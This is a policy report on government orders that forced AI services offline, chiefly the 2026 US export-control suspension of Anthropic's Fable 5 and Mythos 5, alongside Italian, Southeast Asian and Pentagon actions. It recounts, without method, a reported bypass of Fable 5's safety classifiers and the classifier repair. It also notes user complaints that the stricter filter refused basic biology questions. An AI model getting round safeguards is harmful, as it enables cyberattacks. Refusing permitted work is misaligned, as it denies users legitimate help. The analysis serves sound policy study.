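GPT-4o's users blamed OpenAI, as one would expect when the company had made the decision alone. Of the 598 replies to other accounts in Lai's sample, 231 went to Altman and 60 to OpenAI's own account, together almost half. If a government had ordered the removal, some of that anger would presumably have gone elsewhere.

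New rules on humanlike AI services took effect in China on 15 July 2026, and on the same day at least two major platforms removed the companions their users had created. For *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天*, 姜 (2026) interviewed more than ten of these users. One of them, a restaurant owner, was about to tell her virtual boyfriend that she was coming home to cook when she learned from a system message that the platform had deleted him.

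Although a government rule led to the removals, the users directed their anger at the platforms. They filed complaints, and some sued. Many avoided talking about love and said they were defending their digital intellectual property, perhaps because a property claim is less embarrassing and easier to bring to court.

The comparison with a Western country is weak for two reasons. Criticising the government is riskier in China than criticising a company. The platforms also seem to have gone further than the rules required, which gave their users grounds to blame them. As 姜 describes the rules, they banned virtual partners for minors and prohibited companies from encouraging emotional dependence, but did not explicitly require companies to remove every adult's companion.

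In a country with a freer press, users' reaction to a government-ordered shutdown would depend largely on what the company told them. They would first notice the loss in the company's app, and they would complain and ask for refunds there. A company that opposed the order could name the authority responsible and tell users where to write. A company that already wanted to retire the model might welcome the order as an excuse. Such an excuse could have helped OpenAI in August 2025, when it tried to move everyone to GPT-5 and had to back down.

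A government order would also change what protest could achieve. The first #keep4o campaign worked because the person it addressed could restore the model within days and had a commercial reason to do so. A company under a binding order can't restore a model to satisfy its customers. The customers would have to persuade the authority to lift the order or a court to overturn it, and neither body depends on their subscriptions.

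Such a campaign could still attract attention out of proportion to its size. Posts from the 6,270 accounts in Wu's study drew 58 million views. Lai's tentative finding about compulsion suggests that people who feel forced to give up a model are more likely to argue about their rights, and that argument can be made against a government at least as well as against a company. An authority would therefore have reason to explain the danger publicly when it issued the order, because users might otherwise hear only the company's version.

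Lai recommends that developers plan how such relationships end, with archives, optional access to old models and ways to carry parts of a companion over to a new one. Continued access would defeat the purpose of withdrawing a dangerous model, but archives and transfers would not. If users could export their conversations at any time, they would still have a record of their companion even if an order to withdraw the model took effect within hours.

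## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep its two newest models away from foreign nationals, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone that night. According to *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026), this was apparently the first time the US government had forced a commercial AI product offline.

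Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 three days earlier, on 9 June. They share an underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

Much of the public record comes from Anthropic, which was a party to the dispute. It published *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) on the night of the order and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) on the day the government lifted it. Other sources confirm the outline. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official told Bloomberg that Commerce had sent the letter, and reporters later saw copies. But most of the published detail about the technical evidence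 comes from Anthropic.

### The shutdown and the return

The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers that Fable 5's safeguards could be bypassed. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to officials, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), would neither confirm nor deny Jassy's role when a House committee questioned him in July. He said that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and that the government had evaluated the risks itself (S&P Global, 2026).

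Officials seem to have asked Anthropic to act before they ordered it to. Rozenshtein (2026) reports in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the administration had asked the company to fix the fault or pull the model, and that Anthropic refused. According to a news report reposted as The Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic’s Fable 5*, officials consulted the National Security Agency about Amazon's findings and then urged Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. Amodei reportedly asked for more time and information but made no commitment. The news report relies on unnamed officials, and neither of Anthropic's statements mentions such a request.

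Commerce's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer suing the government over the order. Anthropic had disabled both models worldwide by midnight, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*. If that was midnight Eastern time, the shutdown took at most 6 hours and 39 minutes.

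Other companies that offered Fable 5 cut it off the same day. GitHub (2026) suspended it throughout Copilot, its coding assistant, but kept older Claude models such as Opus 4.8 available. The public record of each platform is uneven:

| Where customers used the models | Access ended | Access returned |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own apps and API (Fable 5) | 12 June | 1 July |
| GitHub Copilot (Fable 5) | 12 June | 1 July |
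| Amazon Bedrock (Fable 5) | 12 June | Working at least partly on 1 July |
| Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry (Fable 5) | No separate date published | Soon after 1 July |
| Selected US organisations (Mythos 5) | 12 June | After approval on 26 June |

The government let the models return in stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted a list of "trusted partners" from the restrictions on Mythos 5, along with the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. Anthropic described the partners as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Fable 5 stayed offline for several more days, even though it was the version with more safeguards. This makes sense if the government was worried mainly about who used the model, because anyone could open an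 account to use Fable 5.

Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to its own services the next day and promised to restore it on the three big cloud platforms "as quickly as possible". GitHub also announced Copilot's access on 1 July, in a post that traeai (2026) reproduced.

Claude Fable 5 was only partly available when it first returned to Amazon Bedrock. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) reports that an engineer in Japan got an answer from the model at 3:50 pm local time on 1 July (2:50 am in Washington). But requests through Bedrock's global route failed, and another Bedrock interface did not recognise the model's name. The engineer couldn't establish the cause, so these faults may have been unrelated to the suspension.

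By 1 July, Fable 5 had been on the market for 22 days and offline for about 19 of them.

### A licence requirement for one company

Export controls let the US government restrict what companies send abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the rules under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. They cover technical knowledge as well as physical goods, so emailing a controlled design to another country can be an export. Showing the design to a foreign national inside the United States can also count, as a "deemed export" to that person's home country.

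BIS usually controls an item by adding it to a public list. It can act faster by privately notifying one company, in an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect immediately, and BIS doesn't have to consult the public first. Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security.

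Lutnick's letter to Amodei required Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any destination, or to any foreign person anywhere. He threatened civil and criminal penalties for non-compliance, according to a Bloomberg report in Business Standard. The order was formally a licence requirement, and the letter explained how to apply, but in practice it banned the models until Commerce changed its position. The models came back through negotiation and two further letters.

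Lutnick relied on two legal powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick wrote that such a risk existed, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report carried by iTnews. Bloomberg's reporters, who also saw the letter, wrote that he gave no basis for the restrictions. Both reports can be right if Lutnick stated the conclusion that the law requires but left out the facts behind it. Anthropic also complained that the letter contained no specific details of the concern.

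Commerce made the decision largely alone. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy review export licence applications, but Kessler told the House committee that an "is informed" letter does not need their formal approval. Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress had already asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the Act sets out for emerging technologies. In their letter, sent six days after the order (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026), they also asked what evidence would persuade Commerce to restore access and who would decide. Lutnick's first letter reportedly gave Anthropic no such criteria.

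### Why Americans lost access too

CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order did not require a general shutdown. US citizens and permanent residents could lawfully have kept using both models. Anthropic cut off their access too because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

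A developer can see where a request seems to come from, but location doesn't reliably show the user's nationality. The order's rule about foreign persons covered a French engineer in Boston but not an American on holiday in Paris. Sending the model's services to Paris might still have counted as an export, because the letter covered destinations as well as people.

Business accounts are harder still, because many employees may use software that relies on a single API key. Some requests come from automated processes, and their results may go to staff in several countries. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned businesses that a foreign contractor who uses a controlled model through an internal tool could raise the same legal problem as one who logs in directly.

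Nearly all large companies employ foreign nationals, so even a carefully chosen list of American companies would not have solved this problem. The exemption of 26 June worked because Lutnick extended it to the trusted partners' foreign employees. Otherwise, each partner would have had to sort its staff by nationality before using Mythos 5.

Cutting everyone off also removed a legal risk for Anthropic, which might have been prosecuted if it had tried to block only foreigners and missed a few thousand. American customers lost access too, which gave them a reason to complain to their own government, although there is no evidence that Anthropic shut them out for that purpose.

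*The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as crates with serial numbers that inspectors can trace. A hosted model's servers are a chokepoint, and Anthropic shut off access there within hours, but it couldn't distinguish users by nationality. An order can therefore cut off all of a hosted model's users more easily than a particular group, unless the developer has already verified its customers.

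### Whether using a model is an export

Rozenshtein, a law professor, separates three things the government might have meant to control. The first is the weights. Restricting them would fit the law best, but customers never receive them, so the order would have affected only Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein notes that those employees might include some of the researchers needed to fix the fault.

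The government might instead have treated dangerous answers as exports. The rules define "technology" as information necessary for developing or using controlled items, and instructions for a cyberattack could arguably qualify. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular answers or the controlled items they might help someone build.

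The remaining reading, access to the running model, is the broadest and the hardest to defend. When someone in Toronto sends Fable 5 a question, only the text of the answer crosses the border. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the user receives no underlying technology or source code. According to Mayer Brown, those opinions were still on the BIS website in June 2026. BIS also explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not amount to releasing it.

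Commerce could reply that access gives away more than it seems to. In distillation, a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and uses the answers to train its own, and Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of copying Claude's abilities this way. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this to ordinary software. With much work, an engineer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover that version. It is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should bring access to a model under the rule.

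Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to let BIS regulate remote access to controlled technology. The House passed it in January 2026. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that BIS did not already have this power. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass laws to settle doubt about existing powers.

The order was also much broader than one of the legal powers it relied on. The military intelligence provision applies to named countries, but the order covered Canadians and Britons as well as Russians. Mayer Brown concluded that Fable 5's reported hacking abilities gave the finding of risk some factual basis, but that using that finding to restrict every foreign person worldwide had no precedent.

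Export lawyers reached different conclusions. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* called the government's case "persuasive", arguing that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that officials should stop a leak before they debate the details. Rozenshtein found the legal theory plausible, at least on its face, and stronger than the Pentagon's earlier case for excluding Anthropic as a supply chain risk.

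On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer based in San Jose that makes software for lawyers, asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside. Anthropic was not a party to the case. Legion dropped the suit after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so the court did not rule on whether the order was lawful.

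An order takes effect the same day, but Legion needed 11 days to file its complaint, and the government lifted the controls a week after that. If Commerce keeps each suspension short, it may be able to keep using a doubtful power without having to defend it in court. A developer with an older, more profitable model would have more reason to sue at once and ask a judge to temporarily block the order.

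### The argument over the danger

Sacks said that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic put its consumer product ahead of safety. In his view, export controls were a last resort because the company would not act on its own. Kessler was less dramatic but also insisted that the government had judged the danger for itself.

Anthropic's account is almost the opposite. It said that officials had given it only verbal evidence and that the bypass had exposed a few minor, already known software flaws. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. It also argued that every developer's safeguards can be bypassed to some extent, so applying the same standard to the whole industry would stop nearly all new releases.

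After reviewing Amazon's report, Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models and found that several less capable ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do this too, even Claude Haiku 4.5.

If these results are right, withdrawing Fable 5 did very little to protect anyone from the abilities in the report, because foreign intelligence officers could have switched to GPT-5.5 or Kimi the same evening. But the tests only show what the Amazon researchers obtained, and officials may have been worried about what a more determined attacker could obtain in a similar way. Anthropic, which ran the tests itself and had a great deal to gain from the answer, replied that the technique unlocked one borderline behaviour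 and none of the abilities that set Mythos apart.

The US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, several private organisations and Anthropic's own teams together spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards before launch. None found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the US government had also approved the release. If that account is accurate, one part of the government recalled a model that another had cleared only days before.

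The best evidence for Anthropic may be the opinion of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the repaired safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Kessler had named CAISI when the committee asked him who in Commerce assesses such risks. If Anthropic's account is right, it would be awkward for the department, because flaws in those safeguards had supposedly justified the order.

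But the public knows CAISI's opinion only through Anthropic, which published it on the day the two sides settled. CAISI's praise also doesn't prove that the reported bypass was harmless, because strong safeguards can still have a serious gap. Some coverage made the endorsement sound more precise than it was. *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026) credited CAISI with confirming that the new safeguards block the technique in more than 99% of cases, but Anthropic's post does not attribute that figure to CAISI.

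More than 80 cybersecurity executives and specialists, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, backed Anthropic in an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, accepted that the government must be able to block models in extraordinary situations, MeriTalk reported. But he objected that it had not used a consistent, rules-based process, and that this left room for "impulse and political favoritism".

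Carson's worry about favouritism had some basis. The administration had already clashed with Anthropic over military uses of Claude, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. Rozenshtein reported that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. But the government lifted the order within three weeks, after staff from both sides had met almost daily. An administration that mainly wanted to hurt Anthropic could have kept the order in place much longer.

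### What the shutdown cost

Businesses that had connected their software to Fable 5 lost access on a Friday night without warning. Those whose systems automatically adopted the newest model could have lost access too, even if nobody had chosen Fable 5. Greenberg Traurig advised customers to find every tool that called Fable 5 or Mythos 5 and to check whether contracts or industry rules required them to validate a replacement before switching to it.

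Most customers could probably cope, because they had used Fable 5 for at most three days and could go back to the models they had used the week before, such as Opus 4.8. Anthropic described Fable 5 as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but this presumably counts everyone with access, and far fewer can have come to depend on it by the Friday.

Tech Jacks Solutions' *AI Models News* (2026), citing Forbes, reports that Anthropic offered partial refunds to subscribers who had upgraded between 9 and 14 June to get Fable 5, provided they cancelled by 20 June. It labels this report only partly confirmed. Anthropic did not mention refunds or give a figure for lost revenue in its two statements. The company had recently filed for a stock market listing at a valuation above $900 billion, so a long dispute could have cost it much more than 19 days of sales.

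Legion made the strongest claim of harm. Its software team includes Canadians who work from Canada, and it called the damage "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion argued that AI advances so quickly that a company can't catch up after a suspension. But Anthropic had cut off everyone, so any rivals that relied on Fable 5 faced the same setback. Legion also had a reason to describe the harm in the strongest terms, because it was asking a judge to act urgently.

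Foreign governments had fewer alternatives. Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The Next Web reported that the UK's AI Security Institute was testing the models when it lost access. The institute is one of the leading teams that look for the kind of danger the order was meant to reduce.

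Britain's government asked the White House for an exemption over the weekend and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. That report relies on an unnamed source, but the first exemptions, two weeks later, went only to US organisations. New Statesman (2026) argued that if Washington can cut off an ally without notice, British companies and public services that build on American models are also at risk.

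The order may have affected foreign testing even after the controls ended. In September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting the British institute test it first, and the EU's cybersecurity agency still had no access to the new model, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Washington had already lifted the June controls, so they can't have required this. Anthropic may have been careful about foreign access because it had been punished for it before, or it may have had other reasons.

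### A stricter filter and a conditional return

Anthropic repaired Fable 5 by training a new safety classifier and, as far as its account shows, did not change the model's weights. The company had always set its classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless, so that an attacker who got slightly past them would still not reach anything dangerous. Anthropic says the reported technique got only into this safety margin. The new classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, Fable 5 tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8.

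A block rate of 99% is less reassuring against someone who keeps trying. If one attempt in 100 succeeded and each attempt were independent of the others, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts would succeed would be:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The real risk is probably lower. Anthropic says the few answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker, and it keeps Fable 5 conversations for up to 30 days to spot patterns of misuse. But the figure covers only one known technique. Anthropic doubts that any model can resist every jailbreak and expects people to find more.

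The new classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, although Anthropic did not say how many more. Within days, some users complained that Fable 5 had got worse and refused basic biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Others objected to new limits on how much of their subscription they could use on it. Anthropic promised to make the classifier more precise.

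Anthropic also promised the government that it would look for security risks, work with officials on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity, according to Lutnick's letter of 30 June. The company announced that it would give the government earlier access to its most capable models and reserve computing power for government testing. It also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Under the draft, a jailbreak's severity depends on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker would still have to do, and how easily others could find it.

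With such a scale, the two sides might have argued in June about a score rather than whether Fable 5 was a weapon. Anthropic would presumably have scored Amazon's finding low because weaker models could do the same things. But developers are writing the scale, and a government that distrusted their judgement about one jailbreak might not accept their method for rating every jailbreak.

Commerce kept the right to impose the licence requirement again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. According to Spencer Fane, the letter sets no criteria for doing so and gives Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. The firm also pointed out that the small credits service contracts offer after an outage are inadequate for an 18-day suspension, which may still be too short to let a customer end the contract.

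By mid-July the government had issued no general rule for such cases, though Kessler told Congress then that he expected it to write more rules about releasing frontier models. For the time being he pointed to an executive order that Trump had signed on 2 June, ten days before the letter. The order sets up a voluntary scheme in which developers can show new models to the government up to 30 days before release, and it disclaims any mandatory licensing. But Kessler added that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the scheme, and any developer deciding whether to volunteer after June had to consider what had happened to Fable 5.

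On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It shared their names with officials and described the arrangement as a short-term step. The wider release followed in July. The government delayed public access to that model without an export order, and no customer lost a service.

### A compelled withdrawal under easy conditions

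The June order supports the prediction that removal is technically quick. Anthropic disabled both models in under seven hours. OpenAI needed 24 hours to roll back GPT-4o, but it also had to deploy another version. Restoring Fable 5 took 18 days of negotiation and repair, then about a day of technical work.

The shutdown was also unusually complete. It covered Anthropic's own services and its partners' clouds, and paying customers got no exception like the one that kept GPT-4o available for months. The evidence for this comes from company announcements and a few customers' observations, since outsiders did not publish systematic tests of every platform.

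Anthropic's willingness is harder to classify. If the officials' account is right, it declined to withdraw Fable 5 when they asked, then withdrew it within hours when they ordered it to. In that case, it complied because of the threat of penalties, which makes the shutdown better evidence of government power than any rollback or retirement. But Anthropic did not resist the order. It was clearly prepared to go to court, since it was suing the administration over the Pentagon's decision at the time, yet here it criticised the order, obeyed it and negotiated. The model was three days old and Anthropic had a stock market listing ahead, so this was probably its least damaging option.

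The case counts partly against the prediction that compelled withdrawals are harder than voluntary ones. The sycophantic GPT-4o update is a fair comparison because it was also a few days old and had a close substitute. The ordered withdrawal was faster than the GPT-4o rollback and at least as complete. But it seems to have been more disruptive, because it lasted longer, cut off allied governments and led to a lawsuit, while OpenAI's users got the previous version back.

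Removing a model should be most difficult when many businesses depend on it and its developer has no other model to offer them. Neither condition applied here, because Fable 5 was too new for many businesses to depend on it and Lutnick did not restrict any older Claude model. GitHub could suspend Fable 5 and point its customers to three other Claude models in the same announcement. If Lutnick had also restricted the older models, customers would have had to move to another developer that weekend, and some customers' software would have stopped working. The same letter would also do more damage if Commerce sent it again after businesses had spent a year building on Fable 5.

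## Other government orders and the legal powers behind them

Before the US export-control order of June 2026, other governments had already restricted hosted AI services under privacy, obscenity and child protection laws. The best documented orders are Italy's against ChatGPT and DeepSeek, and three Southeast Asian countries' orders against xAI's chatbot Grok. All five orders targeted foreign developers, so each authority could try to block the service in its own country but could not take the model offline elsewhere.

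### How a country blocks a hosted model

A government can block its residents' access to a service in two ways. It can order the developer to refuse requests from users in the country, whom the developer identifies by their internet addresses, billing details or account records. Or it can order internet providers to block the service, which they often do through the domain name system (DNS), the directory that converts a website's name into its server's numerical address. When a customer's device looks up the blocked name, the provider withholds the correct address and the page fails to load.

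With either method, the model keeps running and users in other countries notice nothing. A virtual private network (VPN), which sends a user's traffic through a server abroad, gets around most blocks of both kinds. A developer that also checks payment details can catch some VPN users.

How much this matters depends on the harm the block is meant to prevent. When a company is collecting residents' data, a block that turns away most residents prevents most of the collection. A national block gives the country very little protection against a cyberattack, because the attacker can use the model from another country.

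### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, a software fault showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed subscribers' names, email addresses and partial card details. The incident led Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (the Garante), to open an investigation. According to its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the Garante was also concerned that OpenAI had not told people it was training models on their data, had no evident legal basis for doing so, and had no means of checking users' ages. Another concern was that ChatGPT made false statements about real people.

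The Garante's president signed an urgent order on 30 March under Article 58 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Article 58 lets an authority limit or ban the processing of personal data. ChatGPT can't answer people without processing their data, so the ban on processing Italians' data in practice prevented the service from being offered to them, although the order did not mention withdrawing a model.

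The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Casilli (2023), in *ChatGPT banned over data privacy*, recounts that ChatGPT still worked in Italy for much of 31 March, the day the Garante announced the order, and that Altman said that evening that OpenAI had withdrawn ChatGPT there. Hypertext dates the block to 1 April. OpenAI seems to have taken about a day to comply, slower than Anthropic in June 2026 but still quick for a company that disagreed with the order. Altman wrote that OpenAI deferred to the Italian government "though we think we are following all privacy laws", Telangana Today reported. The company paused renewals and refunded Italians who had bought a subscription in March.

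A few users' accounts in *ChatGPT disabled for users in Italy* (2023), a thread on OpenAI's forum, suggest that the block missed some people in Italy and affected at least one outside it. Users reported that the API still worked from Italy, as did Microsoft's Bing, which used OpenAI's technology. One got back into ChatGPT with a VPN. Another, an Italian living abroad, lost his subscription and got a refund, apparently because he had paid with an Italian card.

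OpenAI's executives met the Garante by video on 5 April. Six days later the authority set nine conditions in its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, 2023). OpenAI had to meet seven of them by 30 April, and the ban would lapse once it had. These seven included publishing a notice about training data, letting people object to the use of their data, and asking Italian users their age. The other two, a plan for stronger age checks and a public information campaign, had later deadlines.

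Fortune (2023) reported that ChatGPT returned on 28 April after four weeks offline. OpenAI told the Garante the same day that it had met all seven conditions, though some of its measures were modest. The age check relied on users to state their own age, and OpenAI was still researching how to correct false statements about people.

The Garante and OpenAI then argued for months about the information campaign. In November 2024 the authority fined the company €15 million, but a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026 on grounds of jurisdiction (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with an establishment in an EU country deals mainly with that country's regulator. Ireland's regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary in February 2024, so the court held that the Garante should have handed over the case. The court did not examine whether OpenAI had broken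 privacy law (PPC Land, *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*, 2026).

The court's reasoning suggests that Italy could not easily repeat its 2023 ban against OpenAI today, although the court did not rule on that ban. The GDPR still allows a national authority to act alone in an emergency, but only within its own territory and for at most three months.

Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) argues that the temporary ban achieved more than the fine. Within weeks of the ban, OpenAI had published a privacy notice and let people opt out of training, changes that, in the author's view, it would not have made voluntarily. Nobody can check what OpenAI would have done without the ban, but the timing supports this view.

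The Irish regulator has also obtained concessions without cutting off any users. In 2024 it persuaded Meta to pause training on Europeans' public posts, and X agreed to stop using such posts to train Grok after the regulator went to court. Both cases concerned training, so the companies could comply without withdrawing a product.

### Italy's order against DeepSeek

The Garante moved even faster against DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose chatbot became popular around the world in January 2025. It asked the company for information on 28 January and two days later ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. DeepSeek had replied that the GDPR did not apply to it, that it had no plans to enter the Italian market, and that it had removed its app from Italian app stores.

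The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) rejected this argument because people in Italy were plainly using the service. The authority objected that DeepSeek stored their data in China, explained too little about how it used the data, and had no representative in the EU. This time it called the limit "definitive" and set no conditions for lifting it.

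On the day of the order, DeepSeek's website still worked in Italy and registered users could log in. Soon afterwards, Dataconomy's *La prima pietra l'Italia blocca DeepSeek* (2025) reported that some people who already had the app were still getting answers. Cross-Border Data Forum described the ban as still in force in March 2026 and DeepSeek as "effectively excluded" from Italy, but it did not test whether Italians could reach the service.

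The Garante could threaten OpenAI with fines, which OpenAI had reason to take seriously because it wanted to do business in Europe. DeepSeek had no establishment in Italy and denied that the law applied to it. It had also released the weights of its main models, so Italians could run a copy themselves or use one hosted by another company. Using a copy outside DeepSeek's control would address the Garante's concern about data stored in China. If the danger had come from the model's abilities, the order would not have reduced the danger from those copies.

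### Three national blocks on Grok

In early January 2026, Grok users made large numbers of fake sexual images of real people, including children. Indonesia announced a temporary block on 10 January, and Malaysia followed the next day (Ang, 2026, *Malaysia and Indonesia move to ban Musk's Grok AI*). Indonesian officials said Grok lacked effective safeguards against making pornography from photographs of residents (Michigan Public, 2026).

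Before blocking Grok, Malaysia's communications regulator sent X notices on 3 and 8 January demanding better safeguards, citing a law against obscene and offensive content online. X replied to both, but relied mainly on users to report bad images, according to Newswav's *MCMC temporarily restricts access to Grok AI in Malaysia* (2026). The regulator considered this inadequate because it did not address the tool's design, and imposed the block eight days after its first notice.

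On 16 January, the Philippines ordered a block on Grok, and its telecommunications regulator carried it out within 24 hours, according to Manila Bulletin's *CICC to lift access ban on Grok AI* (2026). Accounts differ on the legal basis. Gizguide's *DICT lifts ban* (2026) names the country's cybercrime law, while FEU Advocate's *PH restores Grok access after ban over AI-generated sexual content* names its law against child pornography. The officials may have cited both.

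| Service and country | Legal ground | Method | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy | Privacy law, temporary limit | OpenAI refused Italian users | Returned after 28 days, on 28 April 2023 |
| DeepSeek, Italy | Privacy law, definitive limit | App left Italian stores, but the website still worked on the day of the order | Ban reported as still in force in March 2026 |
| Grok, Indonesia | Rules on online content | Block by internet providers | Conditional return reported on 3 February 2026 |
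| Grok, Malaysia | Communications law | Block by internet providers | Returned after 12 days, on 23 January 2026 |
| Grok, Philippines | Cybercrime or child pornography law | Block by internet providers | End of block announced after five days, on 21 January 2026 |

The blocks were easy to get around. eWeek's *Grok AI Still Works in Indonesia and Malaysia Despite Ban* reported that free or cheap VPNs bypassed them, and Grok's X account told a user that the Malaysian block was "pretty lightweight".

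All three governments nevertheless obtained promises. Malaysia restored access after X confirmed new safeguards, according to The Star's *MCMC restores Grok access to users in Malaysia effective today (Jan 23)* (2026). xAI promised the Philippines that it would disable the image features used to make deepfakes. Indonesia obtained written guarantees, according to Carmona's *Indonesia restores conditional access to Grok AI following X Corp commitment* (2026). FEU Advocate reported that xAI also said it had stopped Grok's account on X, worldwide, from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes.

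The blocks probably had some influence, but xAI also faced an international outcry at the time, so its decision can't be attributed to them alone. The company also gave up very little. It kept the model and restricted one use of it, much as Meta did when it removed a function from Muse Image. Withdrawing the whole model at a government's demand would have been a far larger concession.

### The US government stops buying Claude

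A government can also order its own agencies to stop using a supplier. Other customers keep the model, and the developer doesn't have to switch anything off. The US government did this to Anthropic in early 2026 after a dispute over military contracts. The Defense Department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

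On 27 February President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Defense Department and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth said the same day that he would designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the department formally notified the company in early March. The label comes from procurement laws that let officials exclude a supplier whose products an adversary might sabotage or use for spying. Anthropic argued that the government was using the label to punish an American company for the terms it had insisted on.

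Anthropic sued in two courts, because the department had relied on two laws with different routes for appeal. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the president's directive and one version of the designation. She found that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its public criticism, violating the First Amendment. Her order did not require the department to keep using Claude. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other version of the designation while it considered the case. Anthropic could therefore work with civilian agencies again but remained shut out of Defense Department contracts. Neither ruling was final, and the litigation was continuing when Commerce issued its order in June.

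The time each agency needed to replace Claude is a rough guide to how much it depended on it. The State Department switched its internal chatbot to an OpenAI model within days. Staff who used the chatbot to draft and summarise documents had a close substitute, and the department only had to connect the new model.

The military had a harder task because any replacement for Claude needed security approval before it could run on classified networks, where Claude had been the first leading model available. CBS News reported in March that an internal memo gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. The memo allowed exemptions for mission-critical work that had no viable alternative, if the unit submitted a plan to reduce the risk.

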